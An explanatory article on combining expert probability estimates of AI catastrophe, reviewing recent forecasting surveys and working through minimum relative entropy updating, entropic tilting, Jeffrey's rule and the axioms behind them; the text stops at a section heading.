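# Combining expert probabilities of AI catastrophe by minimum relative entropy, and where the method fails

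## What do experts say about AI catastrophe, and why is combining their estimates hard?

Recent forecasting studies define an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Researchers instead ask informed people for estimates, a process called elicitation when it follows a set procedure. They must then combine the estimates into one. Estimates for AI catastrophe differ so much that the choice of averaging rule alone can change the result by a factor of two or more.

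Some of the newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists and technologists surveyed every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, summarises the ninth survey (Wave 9, May 19 to June 10, 2026) in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert puts the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. Rapid progress means that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts also gave a probability that didn't depend on a scenario, which the institute reports in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

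| Median expert, LEAP Wave 9 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one at the two later dates, and more than twelve times as high at the earliest. These ratios compare scenarios. A median doesn't show how much people's estimates differ, but other studies help with that.

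### Other surveys, other events

The closest older comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI or another large risk, such as nuclear war, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers over several months. For AI catastrophe by 2100, with the same 10% threshold as LEAP, the final median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. For human extinction, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The experts' median was therefore less than six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but nearly eight times for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions,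 so their record since the tournament does not settle which group is right.

A year later, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question concerned the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date attached. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports. A minority of high answers pulls the mean to three times the median. (Wording matters too: depending on how Grace and colleagues asked, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.)

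The two groups answered different questions, so the 2023 survey's 5% and LEAP's 5% do not show that they agree. The 2023 survey counts permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. LEAP counts it only if a tenth of the population also dies. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to recover would count in LEAP but not in the 2023 survey.

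People who work on these risks professionally give higher estimates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security. They gave extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Most of them presumably chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so the high median is not very surprising. Their answers are hard to average because they did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

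The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* shows how far apart two groups can be even when they agree on a definition. The institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse without recovery (for example, a human population below one million for at least a million years). The concerned participants, all of them specialists, gave 20%, about 170 times the 0.12% given by the sceptical participants, who were mainly superforecasters. Because the organisers wanted people who disagreed, the gap between these two camps probably overstates the gap between two experts picked at random.

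Individual answers varied even more. In the 2022 tournament, the 5th percentile estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. These figures come from a reader's calculation posted beneath the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, and they exclude seven people who answered exactly zero.

Surveys even differ in what they count as "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to such harm by late 2030. LEAP's median for AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3%,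 but its threshold is 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people, so both figures could easily be right. LEAP also asks about an even lower threshold, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event by 2050, and the median expert gives that a 62% chance.

No averaging rule can fix a mismatch like this. Anyone combining the estimates first has to sort them by event and date, and will have to discard quite a few of them.

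### Two experts, two averages

Suppose two experts answer exactly the same question about AI catastrophe, and one says 1% and the other says 20%. Explaining how to combine their estimates requires a few terms.

A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. A yes-or-no event has only two outcomes, so the lower expert's distribution puts 0.01 on catastrophe and 0.99 on no catastrophe. The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the distribution, with each possible value weighted by its probability. If we score a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the lower expert's expected score is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, which is the expert's probability of catastrophe. A probability is therefore a kind of average, so a method built to handle averages can take experts' probabilities as input.

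The most familiar way to combine the two experts' probabilities is the *linear pool*, which is their weighted arithmetic average. With equal weights it gives (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105, or 10.5%. This can be read as the probability for someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which expert to believe. The mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey is also a linear pool, with equal weight on each of 1,321 people's answers.

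The *geometric pool* works with odds. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, and 20% corresponds to 1 to 4, or 0.25. The geometric pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds and turns the result back into a probability. For two experts with equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product:

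√(0.0101 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0503, and 0.0503 / (1 + 0.0503) ≈ 0.048

So the geometric pool gives 4.8%, less than half of what the linear pool gives for the same two people. The difference arises because the geometric pool is more sensitive to very small probabilities. If the lower expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls only from 10.5% to 10.0%, while the geometric pool falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric pool zero, whatever the other answers are, and seven people in the tournament gave that answer for extinction. Someone who believes the sceptic's extra zeros carry real information will lean towards the geometric pool, while someone who reads them as a way of saying "very unlikely" will lean towards the linear one.

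Neither pool has a natural way to include the *prior* of the person combining the estimates, which is the probability distribution they held before using the experts' numbers, except by counting that person as one more expert. Someone who thought the risk was 3% before reading any survey has a prior with 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.97 on no catastrophe. A prior can also spread probability over slow and rapid AI progress, with and without a catastrophe in each, or over many possible values of the risk itself.

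Minimum relative entropy updating starts from such a prior and treats the experts' numbers as expected values that the final distribution must match. Among all the distributions that match them, it selects the one closest to the prior, as measured by relative entropy.

Minimum relative entropy is attractive because it changes the prior only as much as the experts' numbers require. But no published study appears to have applied it to a panel of experts on AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute uses medians to combine forecasts, both from its human panel and from the four AI models on its public dashboard. Any worked numbers for minimum relative entropy in this field are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

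### Where the trouble starts

The most immediate problem is that experts contradict each other. The method requires the combined distribution to reproduce each expert's number, but no single distribution can give the same event a probability of both 1% and 20%. The method as stated therefore has no solution if even two experts disagree about one event. A repair has to either loosen this requirement or reinterpret what the experts' numbers are about, and different repairs may give different answers.

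Some estimates only appear to contradict each other, because many are conditional. An expert can consistently hold both of LEAP's figures for 2100, 2% and 10%, since each assumes a different course of AI progress. Public statements are harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three from researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the probability of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The average of 10, 50 and 70 is 43%, but that is not the probability of any particular event. Using such estimates also requires the probability of each condition, which experts often do not give.

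A panel may contain fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had formed their views independently. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Human experts are less uniform, but they do read the same papers and each other's forecasts. The safety leaders at the 2026 summit had a set of memos in common, and one critic complained that the survey partly measured the reading list. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before they read the memos. It is hard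 to say how many independent judgments 59 such answers amount to, and a rule that counts each as independent evidence will produce an overconfident estimate.

The last difficulty is that experts may be unsure of their own numbers. An estimate of 5% could come from months of modelling or from a quick guess. Some evidence, mostly from laypeople, shows how easily such answers move. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event lasting about an hour in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 35 changed their estimate, 29 of them upwards. Only two of the ten who described themselves as experts changed theirs, both downwards. This hints that expert answers are firmer, but ten people are too few to show it. A method that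 must match each stated number exactly treats firm and loose answers the same. Asking for a range as well as a best guess recovers some of the information about how sure someone is. When Kauk did this with the language models, the setting with the most reasoning raised the top of their 90% intervals by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning, while their best guesses hardly changed.

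## How does minimum relative entropy updating work?

The method has to judge how far each candidate distribution lies from the prior, and relative entropy is the measure it uses. For a prior p and a candidate q over the same list of outcomes, Shore (1985), in *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference, and AI*, defines it as

D(q, p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Relative entropy is the sum, over all outcomes, of the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of its ratio to the old probability. The total is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although single terms can be negative. It is called cross-entropy in older papers, and most statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

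Suppose someone starts with the lower expert's 1% for AI catastrophe and moves to the higher expert's 20%. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy of the new distribution to the old is

0.20 × log(0.20 / 0.01) + 0.80 × log(0.80 / 0.99) = 0.599 − 0.170 = 0.429

Shore interprets this number as the average amount of information gained in going from the old distribution to the new one. It depends on the direction of the change, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. Going from 20% down to 1% gives 0.181. Going from 1% up to 20% gives a larger number because the formula weights each outcome by its new probability, and the new distribution gives 20% to an outcome that had only 1% before. If that outcome's old probability had been zero, the number would be infinite. The method always measures from the prior to the candidate, so an outcome with a prior probability of zero stays at zero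 whatever the experts say.

### The problem and its solution

A *moment constraint* requires the expected value of some quantity f to equal a given number m:

Σ qᵢ fᵢ = m

If f is 1 when catastrophe happens and 0 when it doesn't, the constraint fixes the probability of catastrophe, but f can be any quantity with a value in every outcome. Among the distributions that meet the constraint, the method picks the one with the smallest D(q, p).

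Economic forecasters call this procedure entropic tilting. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), for example, uses it to make a baseline forecast match the expected values that define a scenario. In ordinary Bayesian learning, an observation is something the model could have produced, and the model gives a probability for it. West (2021), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, points out that a number imposed from outside is not really data in this sense, so he treats the update as a decision about which distribution to adopt. This is a serious limitation for a panel of experts, because the procedure doesn't account for how likely an expert would be to say 5% if the risk were really 1%.

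The standard way to solve the problem is with Lagrange multipliers, which turn a problem with constraints into one without. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, give the short version for a finite list of outcomes. Attach an unknown number λ to the moment constraint and another, α, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

R = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) − λ(Σ qᵢ fᵢ − m) − α(Σ qᵢ − 1)

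At the minimum, a small change in any qᵢ leaves R unchanged, so its derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

log(qᵢ / pᵢ) + 1 − λfᵢ − α = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives pᵢ exp(λfᵢ) times a constant that is the same for every outcome. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the constant has to be 1/Z(λ):

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(λfᵢ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ pⱼ exp(λfⱼ)

The second derivative is 1/qᵢ, which is positive, so this is a minimum and not a maximum. The name for this operation is *exponential tilting*: multiply each prior probability by the exponential of λ times the constrained quantity, then rescale. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and the exponent becomes λ₁f₁ᵢ + λ₂f₂ᵢ and so on. (Some authors, including Shore, put a minus sign in front of the multiplier, which reverses its sign but not the answer.)

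Tallman and West also give a proof that needs no calculus. Let g be any other distribution that meets the constraint. Then

D(g, p) = D(g, q) + D(q, p)

This holds because log(qᵢ / pᵢ) equals λfᵢ − log Z(λ), and its average depends only on the average of f, which is m under both g and q. Since D(g, q) can't be negative, g can't be closer to the prior than q is. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) compares the identity to Pythagoras' theorem, with relative entropy in place of squared length.

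### Four possible values for the risk

Consider an analyst who thinks that the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 could be 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%, and gives each value a weight of one quarter. This is a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over possible values of the chance itself. Its mean is the analyst's probability of catastrophe:

0.25 × (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.153

The analyst now decides to match 5%, the LEAP panel's median for 2100 when the question specified no scenario. The constrained quantity f is the chance of catastrophe, and m is 0.05. The multiplier that satisfies this constraint is about −4.23.

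| Chance of catastrophe | Prior weight | exp(−4.23 × chance) | Prior weight × factor | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.996 | 0.249 | 36.5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.959 | 0.240 | 35.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.655 | 0.164 | 24.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.121 | 0.030 | 4.4% |

The fourth column sums to Z = 0.683, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The new mean is 0.365 × 0.001 + 0.351 × 0.01 + 0.240 × 0.1 + 0.044 × 0.5, which is 0.05 as required.

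Nearly all of the reduction comes from the 50% value, whose weight falls by a factor of more than five. The two lowest values end up with almost the same weight, even though one is ten times the other, because tilting depends on the differences between the chances, not their ratios, and these two differ by less than one percentage point. After the update, the 50% value has 4.4% of the weight but still supplies 2.2 of the 5 percentage points.

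Many other distributions have a mean of 5%. One puts 55.6% on the 1% value, 44.4% on the 10% value and nothing on the other two. Its relative entropy to the prior is 0.70, against 0.17 for the tilted distribution. By the Pythagorean identity, the difference of 0.53 is this distribution's relative entropy to the tilted one.

A more optimistic analyst gives the same four values prior weights of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, so the prior mean is 1.7%. Matching 5% therefore means tilting upwards, with a multiplier of about +4.16.

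| Chance of catastrophe | First analyst, before | First analyst, after | Optimist, before | Optimist, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 25% | 36.5% | 70% | 62.3% |
| 1% | 25% | 35.1% | 20% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 24.0% | 9% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.4% | 1% | 7.1% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 15.3% | 5% | 1.7% | 5% |

The two analysts began with probabilities that differed by a factor of nine, but they must finish with the same one because the constraint fixes the mean at 5%, and the mean is the probability of catastrophe. Their priors affect only how the weight is spread around that mean. Oddly, the optimist ends up giving more weight to the 50% value than the first analyst does, because raising a low mean to 5% requires extra weight on the highest values.

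This is even easier to see without a second-order distribution. If an analyst puts 3% on catastrophe and 97% on no catastrophe, and then requires the probability of catastrophe to equal an expert's 5%, the result is 5%, because only one yes-or-no distribution meets that requirement. The method discards the analyst's 3% instead of blending it with the expert's 5%. If the probability of catastrophe is all anyone wants to know, and an expert's number constrains it directly, the relative entropy calculation adds nothing.

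The method can add information when the analyst also cares about other quantities. After matching 5%, the first analyst can calculate that the weight on chances of 10% or more falls from 50% to 28.4%. That figure comes from the prior and the rule for changing the prior as little as possible, since the constraint didn't specify it.

### What the multiplier means

In the four-value example, the multiplier λ determines how much weight shifts between high and low values of the chance. Updating multiplies the ratio of the weights on any two values by exp(λ × the difference between them). For 50% and 0.1% the difference is 0.499, and exp(−4.23 × 0.499) is about 0.12, so the weight on 50% relative to the weight on 0.1% falls by a factor of about eight. If the prior already meets the constraint, the multiplier is zero and the prior doesn't change.

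Tallman and West show that the multiplier is also the rate at which the minimum relative entropy changes as the target changes. At a target of 5% that rate is −4.23, so relaxing the target to 5.1%, a change of 0.001, lowers the relative entropy by about 0.004. Economists call this rate a shadow price. A large multiplier, positive or negative, means that the constraint conflicts strongly with the prior at that target.

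With several constraints, the signs of the multipliers are harder to interpret. Tallman and West derive a formula for two correlated quantities with a joint normal prior. Suppose both quantities have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the constraints require means of 1 and 0.5. Both targets lie above the prior, yet the formula gives multipliers of about +1.67 and −0.83. Raising the first mean to 1 would by itself raise the second to 0.8, so the second constraint has to lower it to 0.5. An analyst who matched two related expert estimates this way could therefore misread the negative multiplier as a sign that the second expert was more optimistic than the prior.

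Relative entropy is not very intuitive, so Tallman and West suggest translating it into a likelihood ratio. Each value drawn from the tilted distribution has a likelihood ratio for that distribution over the prior, and the minimum relative entropy is the average logarithm of this ratio across draws. For the first analyst it is 0.17, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.19. Evidence of that strength would move someone undecided between the two distributions from 50% to 54% confidence in the tilted one. By this standard the change from 15.3% to 5% is fairly gentle, mainly because the analyst's prior was so spread out.

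### Finding the multiplier

The constraint determines the multiplier, but in most problems no formula gives it directly. What makes the search manageable is that the tilted mean always rises as λ rises, and that its slope is the variance of f under the tilted distribution. Newton's method uses the slope to guess how far to go:

new λ = old λ + (target − current mean) / current variance

For the first analyst, start at λ = 0, where the tilted distribution is just the prior. The mean is 0.15275 and the variance is 0.0417, so the first step is (0.05 − 0.15275) / 0.0417, or about −2.46. Repeating the calculation gives:

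| Step | Multiplier | Mean of the tilted distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15.3% |
| 1 | −2.46 | 7.7% |
| 2 | −3.78 | 5.5% |
| 3 | −4.19 | 5.04% |
| 4 | −4.23 | 5.00% |

Four steps are enough here, and a spreadsheet can do them. With several constraints, the procedure is the same except that a matrix of variances and covariances replaces the single variance (*Entropy-Guided Multiplicative Updates*, 2025).

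Newton's method can fail from a poor starting point. If the same search starts at λ = 10, almost all the weight is on the 50% value and the variance is tiny, so the first step overshoots to about −62. The next step goes above +1,400, and the search never converges. *Weighted Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025) reports a similar failure in a harder problem, recovering an exponential distribution from its first four moments. Newton's method, applied directly to the moment equations, usually finished far from the true multipliers.

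The remedy in that paper was to treat the search as an optimisation problem. For a single constraint, the function to maximise is

L(λ) = λm − log Z(λ)

The slope of L is the target minus the current mean, so L is flat exactly where the constraint holds. L curves downwards everywhere, so a search can't get stuck on a false peak. A program can find the maximum by taking Newton steps and halving any step that would lower L. The maximum value of L is the minimum relative entropy, which is 0.17 in the example.

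Most analysts would consider more than four possible values for the risk. When the prior is continuous or comes from a large simulation model, it is easier to work with random samples. In the procedure Tallman and West describe, the analyst draws many values from the prior, weights each one in proportion to exp(λf), and rescales the weights to add up to one. The analyst can also use these weighted samples to compute the averages needed for Newton's method, so no integrals are necessary. To get an unweighted sample from the tilted distribution, the analyst draws again from the first sample, using the weights as probabilities.

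The samples also show when the prior and the constraint are far apart. The *effective sample size* is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal, and it shrinks as the weight concentrates on fewer samples. With 10,000 draws from the first analyst's prior, a target of 5% leaves an effective sample size of about 7,900, and a target of 0.2% leaves about 3,100. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* uses the same measure to check whether a scenario is compatible with the baseline forecast. A low value means that the answer rests on a small part of what the analyst originally believed, though it doesn't prove that the target is wrong.

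### Jeffrey's rule and ordinary conditioning

When the constraint is the probability of an event, the multiplier does have a formula. West derives it, and it amounts to the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. The resulting update is Jeffrey's rule, which is named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and is much older than entropic tilting.

Jeffrey's rule applies when someone divides the possible outcomes into cells that don't overlap and together cover everything (a *partition*), and then receives new probabilities for the cells. Each cell takes its new probability, and the outcomes inside it keep their old proportions. Suppose an analyst's prior covers both AI progress and catastrophe, and the analyst then requires a 5% probability of catastrophe:

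| Outcome | Prior | After requiring 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, rapid progress | 2% | 3.3% |
| Catastrophe, slower progress | 1% | 1.7% |
| No catastrophe, rapid progress | 38% | 37.2% |
| No catastrophe, slower progress | 59% | 57.8% |

The two cells are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Rapid progress remains twice as likely as slower progress in the first cell, and the ratio stays at 38 to 59 in the second. Exponential tilting gives the same table because f is 1 throughout the first cell and 0 throughout the second, so it multiplies the probability of every outcome in a cell by the same factor. The Lagrange multiplier is log((0.05/0.95) / (0.03/0.97)), or about 0.53. The probability of rapid progress rises slightly, from 40% to 40.5%, although the expert said nothing about it.

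In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern show that Jeffrey's rule agrees with a full Bayesian analysis, which models how the message came about as well as what it says, only when the message is equally likely under every outcome within a given cell. In the example, an analyst who assumes a catastrophe must think the expert is as likely to report 5% if progress was rapid as if it was slower. That is doubtful for AI, because an expert may well report a higher number after seeing signs that progress will be rapid. The report is then also evidence about progress, which Jeffrey's rule ignores because it keeps the old proportions within each cell.

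Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets a probability of one. If the analyst learns for certain that progress will be rapid, the two slower rows drop out and the others keep their ratio of 2 to 38, which puts catastrophe at 2/40, or 5%. Romano (2026), in *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics*, derives conditioning from the same minimisation by forbidding every outcome outside the event. The relative entropy of the update is minus the logarithm of the event's prior probability, here −log(0.40) = 0.92. It was only 0.006 when the analyst required the 5% directly. Both updates put catastrophe at 5%, but conditioning also eliminates outcomes that the analyst had given a total probability of 60%.

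### When there is one answer, and when there is none

Csiszar proves that the minimisation has exactly one solution if the set of distributions meeting the constraints is convex and closed, and contains at least one distribution whose relative entropy to the prior is finite.

A set of distributions is *convex* if every mixture of two members is also a member. Constraints on expected values, whether exact values or bounds, always produce convex sets. For example, if two distributions both have a mean of 5%, so does any mixture of them. Relative entropy is *strictly convex* in q, which means that the halfway mixture of two different distributions has a smaller relative entropy to the prior than the average of their two values. Two distributions therefore can't tie for closest to the prior, because their halfway mixture would also meet the constraints and would be closer still.

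Without convexity, two candidates can tie for the lowest relative entropy. Suppose an analyst accepts that the probability of catastrophe is either 1% or 20%. For a yes-or-no prior of about 8.8%, both candidates have a relative entropy of 0.059, so the method cannot choose between them. A prior slightly below that gives 1%, and one slightly above it gives 20%.

A *closed* set includes its own boundary. Suppose an analyst with a prior of 3% requires the probability to be strictly greater than 5%. Then 5.1% is better than 6%, 5.01% is better still, and no allowed value is best because 5% itself is excluded. Requiring "at least 5%" closes the set and gives 5% as the answer. Closure is rarely a problem for probabilities, but it can be for unbounded quantities, such as the number of deaths, if the prior has a heavy tail.

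The prior also limits which targets the method can match. Its four values run from 0.1% to 50%, so no reweighting can move the mean outside that range. The multiplier becomes very large in magnitude as the target nears either end, and a target of 0.2% needs one of about −231. A target of exactly 0.1% requires putting all the weight on the lowest value, which no finite multiplier can do. A target below 0.1% has no solution, so someone who used these four values for the risk by 2030 could not match LEAP's slow-progress median of 0.08%. Including smaller values in the prior before solving for the multiplier would fix this.

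Changing the prior does not help with contradictory constraints, such as those from the two experts who gave 1% and 20%, because no distribution satisfies them all.

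## Why minimise relative entropy rather than something else?

When the constraints are compatible, many distributions usually satisfy them, and which one is closest to the prior depends on how we measure closeness. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, mention one alternative, which uses the ratio of the new probability to the old instead of its logarithm:

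D†(q, p) = Σ qᵢ(qᵢ / pᵢ) − 1

Like relative entropy, D† is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. Minimising D† multiplies each prior probability by a straight-line function, a + bf, of the constrained quantity f, whereas minimising relative entropy multiplies it by an exponential function of f. If a + bf would be negative, the probability becomes zero. The table compares the two methods for the analyst who gave 25% weight to each of four possible chances of AI catastrophe.

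| Chance of catastrophe | Relative entropy, target 5% | D†, target 5% | Relative entropy, target 2% | D†, target 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 36.5% | 34.3% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| 1% | 35.1% | 33.8% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| 10% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 14.7% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Both rules give the same probability of catastrophe, because the constraint fixes it. With a target of 5%, the weights are also fairly similar. But for any target below about 3.3%, minimising D† gives the 50% value zero weight. Minimising relative entropy always leaves that value some weight, because an exponential never reaches zero. Someone who cares about the worst possibilities might prefer relative entropy for this reason alone, but its supporters have offered more general arguments.

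### Adding nothing unsupported

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few expected values should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match them. Entropy is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Maximising it is the same as minimising relative entropy to a prior that gives every outcome equal weight. He argued that any other choice would assume something the person had no grounds for. *Why maximize entropy?* describes this attitude as wanting to extract as little as possible from what we have been told, and to reach conclusions only when forced to.

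This attitude applies as well to a single event as to a thousand dice, and it is hard to object to, but it doesn't settle how to measure what we have extracted. Using logarithms leads to relative entropy, and using plain ratios leads to D†. At a 5% target, neither set of weights looks like jumping to a conclusion. At 2%, D† rules out a 50% chance because of one average, which does look like jumping to a conclusion and counts somewhat in favour of relative entropy.

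### Consistency axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to derive the measure instead of assuming it. They wrote down conditions that any reasonable updating rule should meet, and argued that only minimising relative entropy, or something that always gives the same answer, meets them all. In plain words, the conditions are:

- *Uniqueness.* The same prior and the same information always give one answer.
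- *Invariance.* The answer doesn't depend on how we describe the outcomes, for example on whether we record a risk as a probability or as odds.
- *System independence.* If the prior treats two things as independent and we get separate information about each, it doesn't matter whether we update them separately or together.
- *Subset independence.* If the outcomes fall into separate groups, it doesn't matter whether we update the proportions within a group on their own or as part of the whole.

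None of these conditions involves repeated trials, so the argument applies to a one-off event too.

System independence is the condition that D† fails. Suppose an analyst's prior gives AI catastrophe a probability of 3% and a catastrophic pandemic 2%, and treats them as independent, so the probability of both is 0.06%. One expert then says 5% for AI and another says 4% for the pandemic. Minimising relative entropy multiplies the probability of both by 5/3 × 2, which gives 0.2%. This is 5% of 4%, so the risks are still independent. Minimising D† multiplies it by 1 + 2/3 + 1 instead, which gives 0.16%. The probability of a pandemic given an AI catastrophe is then 3.2% rather than 4%, although neither expert mentioned a connection between the two.

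Critics think Shore and Johnson's proof relies on too strong a version of this condition. Uffink argues in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997) that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a family of rules based on Rényi entropies satisfies the reasonable assumptions. These rules differ in a parameter called the order. Relative entropy has order one, and minimising D† gives the same answers as the rule of order two.

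In the pandemic example, an analyst who knows that the risks remain independent can add this as a further constraint, and then D† also gives 0.2%. The two sides disagree about whether the rule should preserve independence when nobody has said that it still holds. Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, calls this requirement strong system independence and recommends a wider family of entropies for strongly correlated systems, where the requirement often fails. Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, likewise find that the axioms allow a one-parameter class of measures. By contrast, Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, argue that Rényi entropy violates both independence axioms and introduces biases that the data don't justify. *Learn your entropy from informative data*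 (2025) adds the axiom that nobody should be able to infer the entropy's order from a completely uniform distribution, which rules out all the wider families it considers except Rényi entropy.

The axioms don't settle the matter, but they do give a decent reason to prefer relative entropy. Minimising it doesn't create links between risks that the prior treats as independent. This may not come up very often for AI. An AI system could help someone engineer a pandemic, for example, so a careful analyst wouldn't treat AI risk and pandemic risk as independent.

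Another argument for the method, which P. M. Williams gave in 1980, is that it includes ordinary Bayesian conditioning as a special case. *Entropic Inference* (Caticha, 2012) describes the general version. The prior covers both the unknown quantity and the data, with a known probability for the data given each value of the quantity. If the constraint is that the data took the values we observed, minimising relative entropy gives Bayes' theorem.

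D† passes the same test. When the constraint fixes the probability of an event, minimising D† also keeps the old proportions inside each cell, so it reproduces conditioning and Jeffrey's rule. Williams's argument therefore shows that the method agrees with Bayes where Bayes applies, but doesn't settle how to update on other expected values.

### Many repeated draws

A different argument comes from counting. Suppose someone rolls a fair die 1,000 times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, not the expected 3.5. About how many of the rolls were sixes?

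With n independent draws from a prior p, the probability that the observed proportions come out close to some distribution q is roughly exp(−n × D(q, p)). Every way of averaging 4.5 is very improbable, but the one with the least relative entropy is far less improbable than the rest. For the die it is:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportion | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

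So we should expect about 347 sixes. Rolling only fours and fives, in equal numbers, would also average 4.5, but the relative entropy would be 1.10 instead of 0.18, which makes this outcome about 10⁴⁰⁰ times less likely. The argument also singles out relative entropy, because it is exactly the exponent in the formula.

Grünwald and Halpern accept this argument when the constraint is an observed average over many outcomes. In that case, they say, minimising relative entropy gives an answer close to that of full Bayesian conditioning, and many successful applications are of this kind.

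However, the result describes the rolls already made. If we know that the die is fair, the chance of a six on the next roll is still one in six. If we aren't sure, an average of 4.5 over 1,000 rolls is excellent evidence that it is loaded, and the rolls are no longer independent draws from our prior. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, makes this point about physical systems: if a long first run strongly favours some outcomes, later trials will very likely favour them too.

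The argument fails for AI catastrophe because an expert's 5% isn't an average that anyone has observed. In the four-value example, the chance of catastrophe has a single value, which must be 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%, so it can't be 5%. We could imagine a thousand worlds whose chances were drawn from the analyst's prior and average 5%, but nobody selected our world from such a collection.

### The worst case under the logarithmic score

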